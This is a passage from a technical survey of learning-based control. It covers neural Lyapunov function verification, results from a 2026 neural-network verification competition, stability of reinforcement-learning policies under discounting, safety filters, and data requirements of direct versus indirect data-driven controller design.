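where a is either 0 or 1. If a = 1, then r = 0 and z = s; if a = 0, then z = 0. The encoding is exact, so the solver can compute the largest possible change in V for the network. The plant's equations are usually not made of ReLU units, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace them with linear upper and lower bounds on each box. The result is then an upper bound on the change in V, which is still enough for a proof if it is negative.

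In the worst case, the amount of computation doubles with every unit that could be on or off within the box. Twenty such units have about a million combinations. Smaller boxes help because more units stay on or stay off throughout the box.

*Bound propagation* computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output from the bounds on the layer before. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, tightens these bounds by optimisation, splits the problem where they are too loose and runs on graphics processors. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026), it handles ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, trigonometric functions and multiplication. The input set must be a box, and the output condition must be linear. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within a time limit.

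The box requirement is awkward because the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues study a related problem where a vendor supplies a finished controller and a regulator wants a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. They train an invertible network to distort the state space until a candidate set becomes a box, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the closed loop maps the box into itself. They found such a set for each of their 45 test systems. The proof guarantees that the state stays in the set, but not that it converges to a target.

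### Lipschitz networks

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of boxes by limiting how steep the networks can be. In principle, this hardly restricts the choice of V, since any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. The slope limit also gives them formulas that bound the network's second and third derivatives.

Let Φ be the quantity that has to be positive, such as V itself. On a box with midpoint m and half-widths v, a bound K on the slope gives

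Φ ≥ Φ(m) − K‖v‖,

while the exact gradient at m and a bound H on the second derivative give

Φ ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖².

Halving the box halves the error of the first bound but divides the error of the second by four. A third version also uses second derivatives at the midpoint. (The decrease condition isn't smooth because the controller's output is clipped at the actuator limits, so it needs a bound of its own.)

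Their worst-case results show how much this helps. For a cube of side 1 with K = H = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the number of boxes is of the following order:

| States | Slope bound only | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2,000 |
| 4 | 16 trillion | 16 million |
| 8 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Actual runs usually need far fewer because many boxes pass early, but both counts grow exponentially with the number of states.

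The plants are in continuous time, with disturbances whose maximum size is known and may depend on the state. V must decrease under the worst disturbance allowed at each state outside the excluded ball. Two more terms in the loss raise V on the boundary of the region and make it more uniform there, so that the largest sublevel set fills more of the region. Training starts from the LQR solution.

Wei and colleagues trained networks for six simulated plants, with four random starts for each setting. Every run produced a verified certificate. The table gives the average time to check the decrease condition when V has two layers. This check was by far the slowest step on the larger plants.

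| Plant | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 16 min; half the runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 2 min; three of four runs timed out | numerical failure | 1.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 8.4 min |
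| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | 9.5 h |

The failures of α,β-CROWN occurred on this formulation, but the program verifies Lyapunov conditions in other work. It also checked that V was positive on all six plants, in at most 14 seconds.

Going from four states to six made the new method about 40 times slower, and going from six to eight made it almost 70 times slower again. Halving the slope limit on V reduced the eight-state check to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues warn against lowering the limit too far, because checking a flatter V to the same tolerance is less precise.

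The certified regions were larger than those of earlier methods. On the pendulum, the region covered 72% to 75% of the state space under study, depending on the number of layers, compared with 23% for LQR and 29% for the 2019 neural method. On the unicycle, it covered 62% to 64%, compared with 51% for LQR and 44% for the 2019 method. The 2019 method's region was smaller than LQR's there, so a neural Lyapunov function isn't automatically better than a quadratic one. Starting from the edge of its region, the new pendulum controller used less control effort on average than the other two, but it took 9.7 seconds to settle, compared with 8.5 for the 2019 method. Because of the disturbances, the certificates guarantee only that the state ends up near the target.

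Methods that use networks are still limited in the number of states they can handle. The matrix in a sum-of-squares search also grows with the number of states, but only polynomially if the degree is fixed. I think the better argument for networks is that they can handle sines, clipped inputs and controllers of almost any shape without first turning the problem into polynomials.

### Networks that are positive by construction

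Some network designs make V positive automatically, so the verifier has to check only the decrease condition. Ledesma Martin and Pauli get the best results with a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz network*, or PLNet, defined by

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

Here G is a network that multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, so V lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². With the paper's settings of μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, these bounds are 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖².

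Squaring the output makes the verification problem quadratic, which generally makes it slower to solve than a linear one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several designs on two discrete-time plants with two states each, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. They trained each design from five random starts and allowed 15 minutes per run.

After certifying the training region, they extended the certified region without retraining by verifying successive rings of states until one failed. The table gives the average area of the certified sublevel set before and after this extension.

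| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

All the runs in the table succeeded. A second kind of convex network, which also led to a quadratic problem, failed on one of its five pendulum runs.

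On the pendulum, the PLNet passed at the first attempt in every run, while the ordinary network needed more than five rounds on average. Even with the quadratic check, the final stage of training and verification took 57 seconds for the PLNet, compared with 93 for the ordinary network.

On the vehicle, the largest region after the extension came from a plain quadratic V with a neural controller. On the pendulum, the PLNet did better under tighter limits. In single runs with μ = 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 increased the final area from 232 to 1,511. A small ratio of ν to μ forces the sublevel sets to be nearly round, and given these results, a more flexible V may not certify a larger region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that overly strict limits can make training fail.

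The pendulum is a fairly easy test, because its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2026 edition included a Lyapunov benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The plant is a quadrotor with six states that moves in a vertical plane. In each of the 80 problems, the verifier must determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The time limits average 27 seconds per problem and total 0.6 hours.

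The team replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that more tools could handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to this network, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

α,β-CROWN came first over the whole main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks that ranged from image recognition to aircraft collision avoidance. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

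Ladner and colleagues counted 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from one early-stage verifier, 94 from the verifier that came fourth and one from α,β-CROWN. The competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it can catch a false claim that none exists only if another verifier finds one or the answer is known in advance. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, just as Lean already checks some certificates from numerical solvers.

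### If the plant is unknown

A verifier needs equations, so when the plant is unknown, it can only certify a model together with a bound on the model's error. Wei and colleagues treat that error as a disturbance, and they stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the bound. For the tank with k = 1.5 and any |x| ≤ 1, the model's next state is at most 0.7 times as far from the target as the current one, so V = x² still falls if the prediction is wrong by less than 0.3|x|. The verifier can prove the factor of 0.7, but whether the error stays below 0.3|x| has to be checked against the real tank.

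Hu and colleagues start from data. Like the library-based methods of the last section, their method needs a list of all the functions in the dynamics, so that

ẋ = A·Z(x, u),

where Z is the list and only the coefficients A are unknown. The list may include functions that turn out not to matter. Without noise, a recording of states, inputs and rates of change determines A if the recorded values of Z satisfy a rank condition. The engineer then runs the training loop on the identified model, with dReal as the verifier. The method is therefore indirect, although the controller and the Lyapunov function are both networks.

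They tested it on two simulated plants with three states each. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, was identified from 300 samples, and the levitation system from 50. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 80 units, and dReal verified the conditions outside the excluded ball for both plants. For the levitation system, a final hyperbolic tangent in the controller kept the input within the actuator's limits, so the verifier didn't have to check those limits.

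With noise, the recorded rates of change are X₁ = AZ₀ + D, where Z₀ holds the recorded values of Z and D the unknown errors. Hu and colleagues assume a bound DDᵀ ≼ ΔΔᵀ on the total error, as the linear methods for noisy data do. At each state x, let c be the weights that combine the recorded samples into Z(x, π(x)). The true rate of change of V is then ∇V·(X₁ − D)c. Since D is unknown, they use an inequality that holds for every allowed D and every α > 0:

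−2∇V·Dc ≤ α‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + ‖c‖²/α.

So V falls for every plant consistent with the data if

2∇V·X₁c + α‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + ‖c‖²/α < 0

at every state in the region except the target. This condition contains only known quantities, so dReal can check it. Training adjusts α along with the two networks. The best α differs from state to state, and using a single value everywhere makes the condition stricter than necessary.

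They demonstrated this version on a pendulum with 50 samples, each with an error of at most 0.01 in the measured rate of change. dReal verified the condition outside a ball of radius 0.05. The sampled curvature estimate could be about four times too low before the local proof failed, a wider margin than for the levitation system.

More data made the proof harder in these experiments. Hu and colleagues convert the limit on each sample's error into a looser limit on the total error, and that limit grows with the length of the recording. For the pendulum, it is 0.1 with 50 samples and 0.45 with 1,000, the longest recording for which they report a certificate.

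## The case for reinforcement learning, with or without a proof

Some machines have no equations that are both accurate and simple enough for a verifier to check. For example, a walking robot's feet strike the ground several times a second, and each contact changes the dynamics abruptly. Engineers often use *reinforcement learning* (RL) to control such machines. The controller, which RL researchers call the *policy*, is usually a neural network. It runs in a simulator many times, each time step receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training adjusts the network to raise the total reward. If the finished policy passes its tests, many engineers use it without a stability proof.

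The main argument for RL is that it works on tasks where other methods fail. Schoellig and colleagues give walking quadrupeds and racing drones as examples. The engineer supplies a reward and a list of states and inputs, and needs no equations beyond those in the simulator. Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) add in *ContractionPPO* that control methods often need a carefully designed reference trajectory, which is hard to construct for a quadruped, while an RL policy generates the motion itself.

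If a pendulum's motor can produce only a fifth of the largest torque that gravity exerts, the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the upright position. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) reports that verified regions for this task are typically small neighbourhoods of the upright position. RL policies learn the whole swing-up, but without a stability guarantee.

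In their overview of learning-based control, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic", but tests do provide statistical evidence. If 10,000 random starts all converge in simulation, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 starts drawn the same way would fail. This evidence may be more useful than a proof about a badly simplified model. But it applies only to that simulator and that way of choosing starts, and even rare failures could fill a whole region of the state space.

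### How training works

*Policy gradient* methods use sampled trajectories to estimate how changes to the network's weights would affect the total reward, then move the weights in the direction that raises it. *Actor–critic* methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the *value function*, which is the total future reward from each state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor–critic method.

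Schoellig and colleagues train a policy to swing up a pole on a cart. The reward multiplies three factors that favour an upright pole, a cart near the centre of its track and a low angular velocity. During training, the policy sometimes applies random forces to discover better actions, so its performance can temporarily get worse.

RL usually multiplies the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. This keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite when rewards are bounded, and a smaller γ can reduce the data needed for learning. Control engineers minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, but the mathematics is the same.

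### An optimal controller can be unstable

For the example plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with a cost of x² + 10u² per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the optimal controller is u = −0.144x. This gives the closed loop x⁺ = 1.056x, so the state diverges even though training has found the exact optimum.

Each step multiplies x² by 1.115, but discounting halves the weight of each successive cost, so the costs still sum to 2.73 from x = 1. The stabilising controller u = −0.25x has a total cost of 2.96 from the same start. Under this objective, letting the deviation grow therefore costs less than using the extra control effort to shrink it. Without discounting, the optimal gain is 0.488 and the loop is x⁺ = 0.712x.

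Discounting can destabilise even a plant that is stable without control. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a two-state example whose uncontrolled state shrinks by 3% a step in the long run. The optimal controller keeps the plant stable when the discount factor γ is below 0.02, destabilises it between 0.02 and 0.12, and keeps it stable above 0.12. So a higher γ isn't always safer, though stability is guaranteed when γ is close enough to 1.

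### When the value function is a Lyapunov function

Let V(x) be the lowest discounted cost from x, and let ℓ be the cost of the current step under the optimal controller. By definition, V(x) = ℓ + γV(x⁺), so

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ]/γ.

V therefore falls exactly when ℓ > (1 − γ)V(x). At x = 1 in the unstable example, ℓ is 1.21 and (1 − γ)V is 1.36, so V rises. If the control weight is reduced from 10 to 1 with the same discount factor, ℓ is 1.29 and (1 − γ)V is 0.83, so V falls and the loop is stable.

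If V(x) is never more than C times the current cost, any γ above 1 − 1/C guarantees stability. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives sufficient conditions for nonlinear plants. In the example, the undiscounted cost from x is 6.86x², and discounting can only lower it, so C = 6.86 works and any γ above 0.854 guarantees stability. The true threshold is 0.588.

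If the cost doesn't penalise every state directly, ℓ can be zero away from the target, and V alone may not be enough to prove stability. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, assume that the plant is controllable in a suitable sense and that the cost eventually reveals the state. They prove that, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal controller brings the state into that neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. Under stronger assumptions, they prove stronger kinds of stability.

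For linear plants, adding a quadratic term to the value function V gives a Lyapunov function, and linear matrix inequalities give a threshold for the discount factor γ above which that function is valid. This threshold can be much higher than necessary. For x⁺ = 2x + u with a cost of x² + u², the closed loop is stable for γ above 1/3, but the method certifies stability only above 0.809.

de Brusse and colleagues reduce this caution. In their two-state example, V itself provably falls at every step only for γ of at least 0.97. They derive a weaker condition from the eigenvalues of the closed loop, and it holds from 0.30 upwards. They also show that adding a suitable quadratic term to V gives a Lyapunov function exactly when the loop is stable. Earlier methods required the added term to be nonnegative, but here it may be negative for some states. If the optimal controller is unstable, their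 other algorithms search for a stabilising one with nearly the same cost.

With random disturbances, V can fall only on average. In continuous time with discount rate ρ, *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) requires the running cost to be at least (ρ + η)V − d for some η > 0 and d ≥ 0. V then falls on average wherever it is large enough.

Discounting also helps when the model is wrong. According to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), it reduces the effect of errors and makes the value function smoother.

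Most of these results concern exactly optimal controllers, while deep RL only approximates the optimal policy and its value function. An engineer can use the theory to choose a cost and a discount factor, but still has to check the trained policy.

### Policy gradient on a linear plant

For a linear plant, the policy is just a gain, and researchers can analyse the whole training process. Let the example plant have the controller u = −kx, a cost of x² + u² per step and no discounting. From x = 1 the total cost is

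J(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²)

for k between 0.2 and 2.2, and infinite for all other gains. To estimate the slope at k = 0.40 without knowing the plant, the engineer can simulate k = 0.35 and k = 0.45. The costs are 4.05 and 2.75, so the slope is about −13. With a step size of 0.02, the gain moves to 0.66 and the cost falls from 3.22 to 2.03. The minimum is 1.95, at k = 0.79.

Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent with suitably small steps converges to the global optimum from any stabilising gain, even though J is not convex in the gain matrix K when there are several states and inputs. The main reason is that the excess cost J(K) − J* is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, so the gradient can vanish only at the optimum. J also goes to infinity at the edge of the set of stabilising gains. Small enough steps that lower J therefore stay inside this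 set, and every gain along the way stabilises the plant.

However, policy gradient has to start from a gain that already stabilises the plant. At k = 0 the example plant diverges, so the cost is infinite and there is no slope to follow. Fazel and colleagues left open the problem of using policy gradient to find a first stabilising gain.

### Raising the discount factor gradually

Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021) solved this problem in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* with a method they call *discount annealing*. It uses the fact that a discounted problem for the plant (A, B) has the same cost as an undiscounted one for the damped plant (√γA, √γB). If γ is small enough, the damped plant is stable with no control, so policy gradient can start from K = 0. The method then repeats three steps.

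1. Run policy gradient until the gain is nearly optimal for the current γ.
2. Keep that gain and raise γ until its cost is between 2.5 and 8 times what it was, or until γ reaches 1.
3. Use the gain as the starting point for the next round.

With a control weight of 10, the example plant can start at γ = 0.5, since √0.5 × 1.2 is 0.85, which is below 1. Policy gradient moves the gain from 0 to 0.144, which still doesn't stabilise the real plant. But the discounted cost of this gain is finite for any γ below 0.897, and at γ = 0.8 it is about four times as high as at γ = 0.5. The second round, at γ = 0.8, gives a gain of 0.356, which does stabilise the plant. The cost of this gain rises by only half when γ goes from 0.8 to 1, so the third round can drop the discount and end at a gain of 0.488.

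The method works because an LQR gain tolerates some error in the plant. A gain that is nearly optimal for one damped plant also stabilises a slightly less damped one, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that γ can grow by at least a fixed factor each round. They bound the number of rounds by 64·tr(P)⁴·log(1/γ₀), where P is the undiscounted Riccati solution and γ₀ is the first discount factor. For the example plant with equal weights and γ₀ = 0.5, the bound is about 640 rounds, although the gain from the first round already stabilises the plant.

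Solving a single discounted problem from K = 0 does not always produce a stabilizing controller. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a two-state plant in which one state doubles at every step without control. For every choice of positive definite cost weights and every discount factor γ small enough to start from K = 0, there is an input matrix B for which the plant is controllable but the optimal discounted controller does not stabilize it.

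The method extends to smooth nonlinear plants, but the proof then covers only a neighbourhood of the target, and the simulator must be able to damp the dynamics, which a physical machine can't do. The gain also has whatever weaknesses the LQR solution has. In cart-pole simulations, the resulting controllers were competitive with H∞ designs.

### Ways to add a guarantee

These theorems cover linear gains, while most RL policies are neural networks. The table compares the main ways to add a guarantee to such a policy.

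| Method | Condition | Status | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | a Lyapunov function falls | encouraged at sampled states | a simulator |
| Certificate fitted after training | a Lyapunov function falls over several steps | sampled | a simulator |
| Training with a verifier | the same | proved for the model | equations |
| Restricted policy structure | every available policy is stable | enforced, if the assumptions about the plant hold | known structure or bounds |
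| Contraction reward | trajectories approach each other | encouraged at sampled states | a model and a simulator |
| Safety filter | the state stays within limits | enforced at every step, for the model | a model |

### Lyapunov penalties and certificates

In actor–critic training, the engineer can add a penalty whenever a candidate Lyapunov function rises between one sampled state and the next. Long and colleagues report that Hejase and Ozguner did this for automated driving in 2023. The penalty's weight must be large enough to outweigh the rest of the objective. In the unstable example with γ = 0.5, if training adds λ·max(0, (1.2 − k)² − 1) to the cost, the best gain is still destabilising for any λ below 1.2. For larger λ, the best gain is exactly 0.2, where the deviation neither grows nor shrinks, so the engineer must also require some margin. The engineer cannot work out in advance how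 large λ has to be without knowing the plant.

Some RL methods instead limit the expected total of a safety cost. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01, the policy may still crash in one run out of a hundred.

Long and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and look for a certificate afterwards. They add a neural network to the policy's value function and replace the usual decrease condition with

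(1/M)·Σ σᵢV(xᵢ) < V(x),

where x₁, …, x_M are the next M states and the nonnegative weights σᵢ add up to at least M. V may rise for a few steps, but at least one of the next M values must be lower than the current one. For the loop x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ from the first section, the squared distance from the target is not a Lyapunov function. But after five steps it is always at most 0.39 times its starting value, so it meets the new condition with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step.

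For x⁺ = 2x + u, whose true threshold is γ = 1/3, looking two steps ahead lowers the certified value from 0.809 to 0.623, and larger M brings it closer to 1/3.

On the pendulum with the weak motor, Long and colleagues fitted certificates with M = 15 to policies from three RL algorithms. The condition, which excludes a small ball around the target, held at all 10,000 test states. On a cart with a pole, with M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 test states for two policies. They did not certify the PPO policy there because it failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states. These tests do not prove that the condition holds at every state.

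Long and colleagues also trained new controllers together with certificates and proved the multi-step condition with the verifier α,β-CROWN. This required known equations and fixed weights σᵢ. Increasing M from 1 to 3 raised the certified volume from 42.9 to 89.6 on a pendulum, from 21.8 to 23.9 on a path-following task and from 103 to 114 on a six-state quadrotor. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states. A trajectory may leave the certified region for a while before it converges.

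### Policies that are stable by construction

An engineer can also restrict the policy so that training can't produce an unstable loop. For the example plant, let

u = −1.2x + 0.9g(x),

where g is a network with g(0) = 0 and a slope between −1 and 1 everywhere. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9g(x), so the deviation shrinks by at least 10% a step whatever the weights of g are. RL can then optimise g freely, even if training stops early. But the restriction depends on the number 1.2. If the plant's true coefficient differs from it by 0.1 or more, the guarantee fails.

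*Stable modular control via contraction theory for reinforcement learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2024) splits the stability problem for nonlinear plants into parts that reduce to linear constraints on how the network's output changes with its input. Fixing the signs of some weights can be enough to meet these constraints. However, the method depends on a change of coordinates that may not exist for a given plant.

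Another option is to let RL choose among hand-designed controllers, as Perkins and Barto proposed in 2002. If all the controllers lower the same Lyapunov function, that function falls whichever controller the policy picks. Without a shared function, switching between stable loops can destabilise the plant, as the section on adaptive control showed.

In *L-Learning*, Quan and Li (2026) learn a robot's kinetic and potential energy from data, without trial and error, and use them to derive a tracking controller. Their Lyapunov function decreases if the total model error d is nearly constant. This is a strong assumption because d depends on the robot's position, velocity and acceleration. If d changes, the derivative of the Lyapunov function gains a term proportional to the rate of change ḋ, and this term can make the derivative positive.

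### Contraction and CARL

A closed loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. Contraction suits robots that have to follow a moving reference. The quantity δxᵀM(x)δx measures the distance between nearby trajectories, where δx is their difference and the *contraction metric* M(x) is a positive definite matrix that may depend on the state. It plays the role of a Lyapunov function.

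Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use such a metric to define the reward. Their method, CARL, first fits a neural model of the plant. It then alternates between training a network that produces M(x), with penalties for violating the contraction conditions at sampled states, and training a policy with PPO to maximise

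R = 1/(1 + δxᵀMδx),

where δx is now the tracking error.

If a contracting policy exists, the optimal policy provably makes the tracking error converge to zero for any γ between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the unstable example, because the reward in the proof doesn't penalize control effort. Without that term, the optimal gain for the example plant is 1.2 at every discount factor. The proof works because the contracting policy's penalty falls at every step, so the optimal total is less than the current penalty divided by 1 − γ, which is the condition for V to fall.

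However, the theorem doesn't certify the trained network, because PPO finds only an approximate optimum and the metric is learned using penalties at sampled points. A second theorem guarantees exponential convergence if γ is below a threshold. With the target contraction rate of 0.5 and ten decisions a second, as on one of the robots, that threshold is at most about 0.11, but the experiments used γ = 0.99.

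A third theorem uses test trajectories to bound the effect of model error with a chosen probability. The quantity it bounds is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of steps. For any bounded error, this quantity goes to zero as the number of steps grows, so the theorem gives little information about how large the error is.

Cho and colleagues compared CARL with four baselines in simulation. C3M trains a metric and a policy together by penalising violations, without RL. Plain PPO uses the same reward as CARL, but with M replaced by the identity matrix. The other two solve Riccati equations during operation, for a linear or a state-dependent model. The table gives the average accumulated tracking error, where lower is better.

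| Plant | States | CARL | C3M | PPO | State-dependent LQR | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 7.88 | 9.6 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 7.49 | 29.6 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Drone near the ground | 6 | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 5.67 | 5.7 |
| Quadrotor | 10 | 5.55 | 6.97 | 5.84 | 5.73 | 5.79 |

CARL's error on the take-off aircraft was 41% lower than the best baseline's. On the last two plants, its advantage was 6% and 3%, well within the reported uncertainty. CARL draws its metrics at random during training to explore more of them, and on the aircraft this gave a 15% lower error than a deterministic version.

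When the model was learned from a smaller and narrower dataset, C3M's error on the car rose from 1.06 to 10.8, while CARL's rose only to 1.47. But CARL's policy was trained in a simulator with the true equations and used the learned model only for the metric, whereas C3M relied entirely on the learned model.

Cho and colleagues then tested CARL, C3M and PPO on a wheeled TurtleBot3 Burger, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged Jethexa robot with 23 states. For each robot they recorded 26 trajectories, used 20 to fit a simulator and five to select a policy, and tested on the last one from five starting positions. CARL had the lowest error on all three robots. On the TurtleBot, C3M failed to follow the path and PPO jittered. On the drone, all three methods had large errors, and C3M and PPO also left the safe area early.

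Cho and colleagues left the LQR baselines out of these tests because they considered them too slow. In simulation, the baselines needed 1 to 30 milliseconds per decision, while the robots allowed 50 to 100, so at least the TurtleBot could probably have run them. Cho and colleagues list a comparison with well-tuned classical controllers as future work.

Zinage and colleagues also combine PPO with contraction, and they tested their method on a walking quadruped. Their method adds a contraction term to the reward, but Cho and colleagues object that doing so has not been shown to produce a contracting policy. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) reports training a contraction-based RL controller on real hardware.

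### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each input the policy proposes and, if the input would lead to a violation, changes it as little as possible. Suppose the example plant must stay within |x| ≤ 1. One common filter uses a *barrier function*, which is nonnegative in the safe set. Here the function is b(x) = 1 − |x|, and the filter allows b to shrink by at most half in a step. At x = 0.9, the policy proposes u = 0, which would take the state to 1.08. The filter applies u = −0.13 instead, and the state goes to 0.95.

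If the policy keeps proposing zero, the state slowly approaches 1 and never returns to the target. The filter guarantees that the state stays within its limits but not that it converges. For convergence, the filter could require V = x² to fall by 10% at each step, which gives u = −0.23 at x = 0.9. On a general plant, this approach needs a control Lyapunov function.

Schoellig and colleagues describe other ways to find the safe inputs. *Reachability analysis* computes nearly the largest possible safe set on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive filter plans ahead, as predictive control does, and so needs more computation during operation. *Model predictive shielding* simulates one fixed backup policy and switches to it when the proposed input would lead to a state from which that policy could not safely recover.

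Filters can also help during training. In the cart-pole example, Schoellig and colleagues required the cart to stay between −1 and 2.4 and applied a barrier filter throughout training. The cart stayed within the limits, and the policy reached high rewards after fewer interactions than without the filter.

All these filters predict the next state, so they need a model. If the example plant's true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the barrier filter above lets the state go from 0.95 to 1.07, outside the limit. Robust versions account for the worst model error within a known bound.

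## Does skipping the model save data or cost it?

A safety filter needs a model, but engineers disagree about whether the controller itself should be designed from one. Much of that disagreement is about how much data each approach needs.

Skipping the model avoids errors from fitting the wrong kind of model, and a recording that is not enough to identify the plant can still be enough to find a stabilising gain. Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021), in *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, add that identification usually gives statistical error estimates, while robust design usually needs hard bounds, so uncertainty in the data is difficult to carry through to the controller. However, identification compresses a long recording into a few coefficients, and fitting them averages out much of the noise.

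### What noise does to a direct design

Suppose an engineer tests the example plant three times. The first two tests start from x = 1 with u = 0, and the state goes to 1.1 in one and 1.3 in the other because of disturbances of −0.1 and 0.1. The third test starts from x = 0 with u = 1, and the state goes to 1.

A direct method takes weighted combinations of such samples. Weights of 6.5 and −5.5 on the first two tests give a combined state of 1, a combined input of 0 and a combined next state of 7.15 − 7.15 = 0. The plant therefore appears to reach the target in one step without control. A direct LQR design that ignores the noise would return K = 0, because no other gain would appear to have a lower LQR cost, and the real plant would diverge.

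The smallest weights that give the same state and input are 0.5 and 0.5, and they correctly predict a next state of 1.2. Direct methods for noisy data therefore restrict the weights or penalise large ones.

### Small and large datasets

*On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) compares the two approaches on linear plants with random disturbances. The engineer runs N experiments of T steps, each starting from rest and using random inputs, then plans T inputs that should bring the output close to a reference.

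The direct method rules out misleading weights like 6.5 and −5.5, which makes it equivalent to predicting all T outputs from all T inputs by least squares. It therefore has an implicit model with about T² coefficients. The indirect method fits a recurrence that predicts the next output from the last few inputs and outputs. A recurrence spanning L steps has only about 2L coefficients, and each experiment provides T − L + 1 overlapping windows to fit them.

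Ignoring constants, the squared random error scales as T²/N for the direct method and L²/(N(T − L + 1)) for the indirect one. With T = 20 and L = 3, these are 400/N and 0.5/N. The indirect method therefore does better on small datasets, but the direct method does better on large ones because its error goes to zero while the identified model keeps a bias.

The bias has two causes. One is a recurrence too short for the plant's true order. The other is that the recurrence uses past outputs as predictors, and these contain noise. Take a plant in which each disturbance e acts for two steps:

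y⁺ = 0.5y + u + e + (previous e),

where u and e are independent random sequences with standard deviation 1. The current output y already contains the previous e, so least squares attributes part of that disturbance's effect to y. The estimate of the coefficient 0.5 converges to 0.69, however long the recording. The direct method predicts only from the inputs, which the engineer chose independently of the noise, so its errors average out.

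This second cause depends on the fitting method. If the engineer measures the whole state and each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones, least squares has no lasting bias, which is why the error bounds of Dean and colleagues shrink to zero. Methods that also model the noise can remove the bias in other cases. *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* tested a standard identification method on a fifth-order linear plant. With the correct model order, both the direct and indirect routes approached the best possible cost as the recording grew, and the indirect route did better on short recordings. With an assumed order of 6, the indirect route no longer converged to the optimum, and the direct route overtook it.

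So with a lot of data, direct design has an advantage only over a badly chosen model. Krishnan and Pasqualetti conclude that neither method is always better. In their simulations, a model with an unnecessarily long recurrence fitted the noise and performed worse than the direct method, while the direct method got much worse as the planning horizon T grew.

### Certifying a switched network

Vuille and colleagues compared how much data each route needs to prove stability, whereas the comparisons above measured how well a plan performed. Their example is a group of agents that try to reach agreement while the network connecting them switches among three unknown layouts. The dynamics are x⁺ = Aⱼx with five states, and the engineer never sees which matrix Aⱼ is active. With no controller to design, the task is to prove that disagreement converges to zero under every possible switching sequence.

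Each sample consists of a random starting state of length 1 and a noisy measurement of the state one step later. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each direction.

The direct method looks for a quadratic V and the smallest factor γ such that √V is multiplied by at most γ in every sample. It then bounds the share of unseen states where this limit might not hold, and raises γ to allow for them. If the raised γ is below 1, the network is stable with 95% confidence.

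The indirect method splits the samples in half and proceeds as follows.

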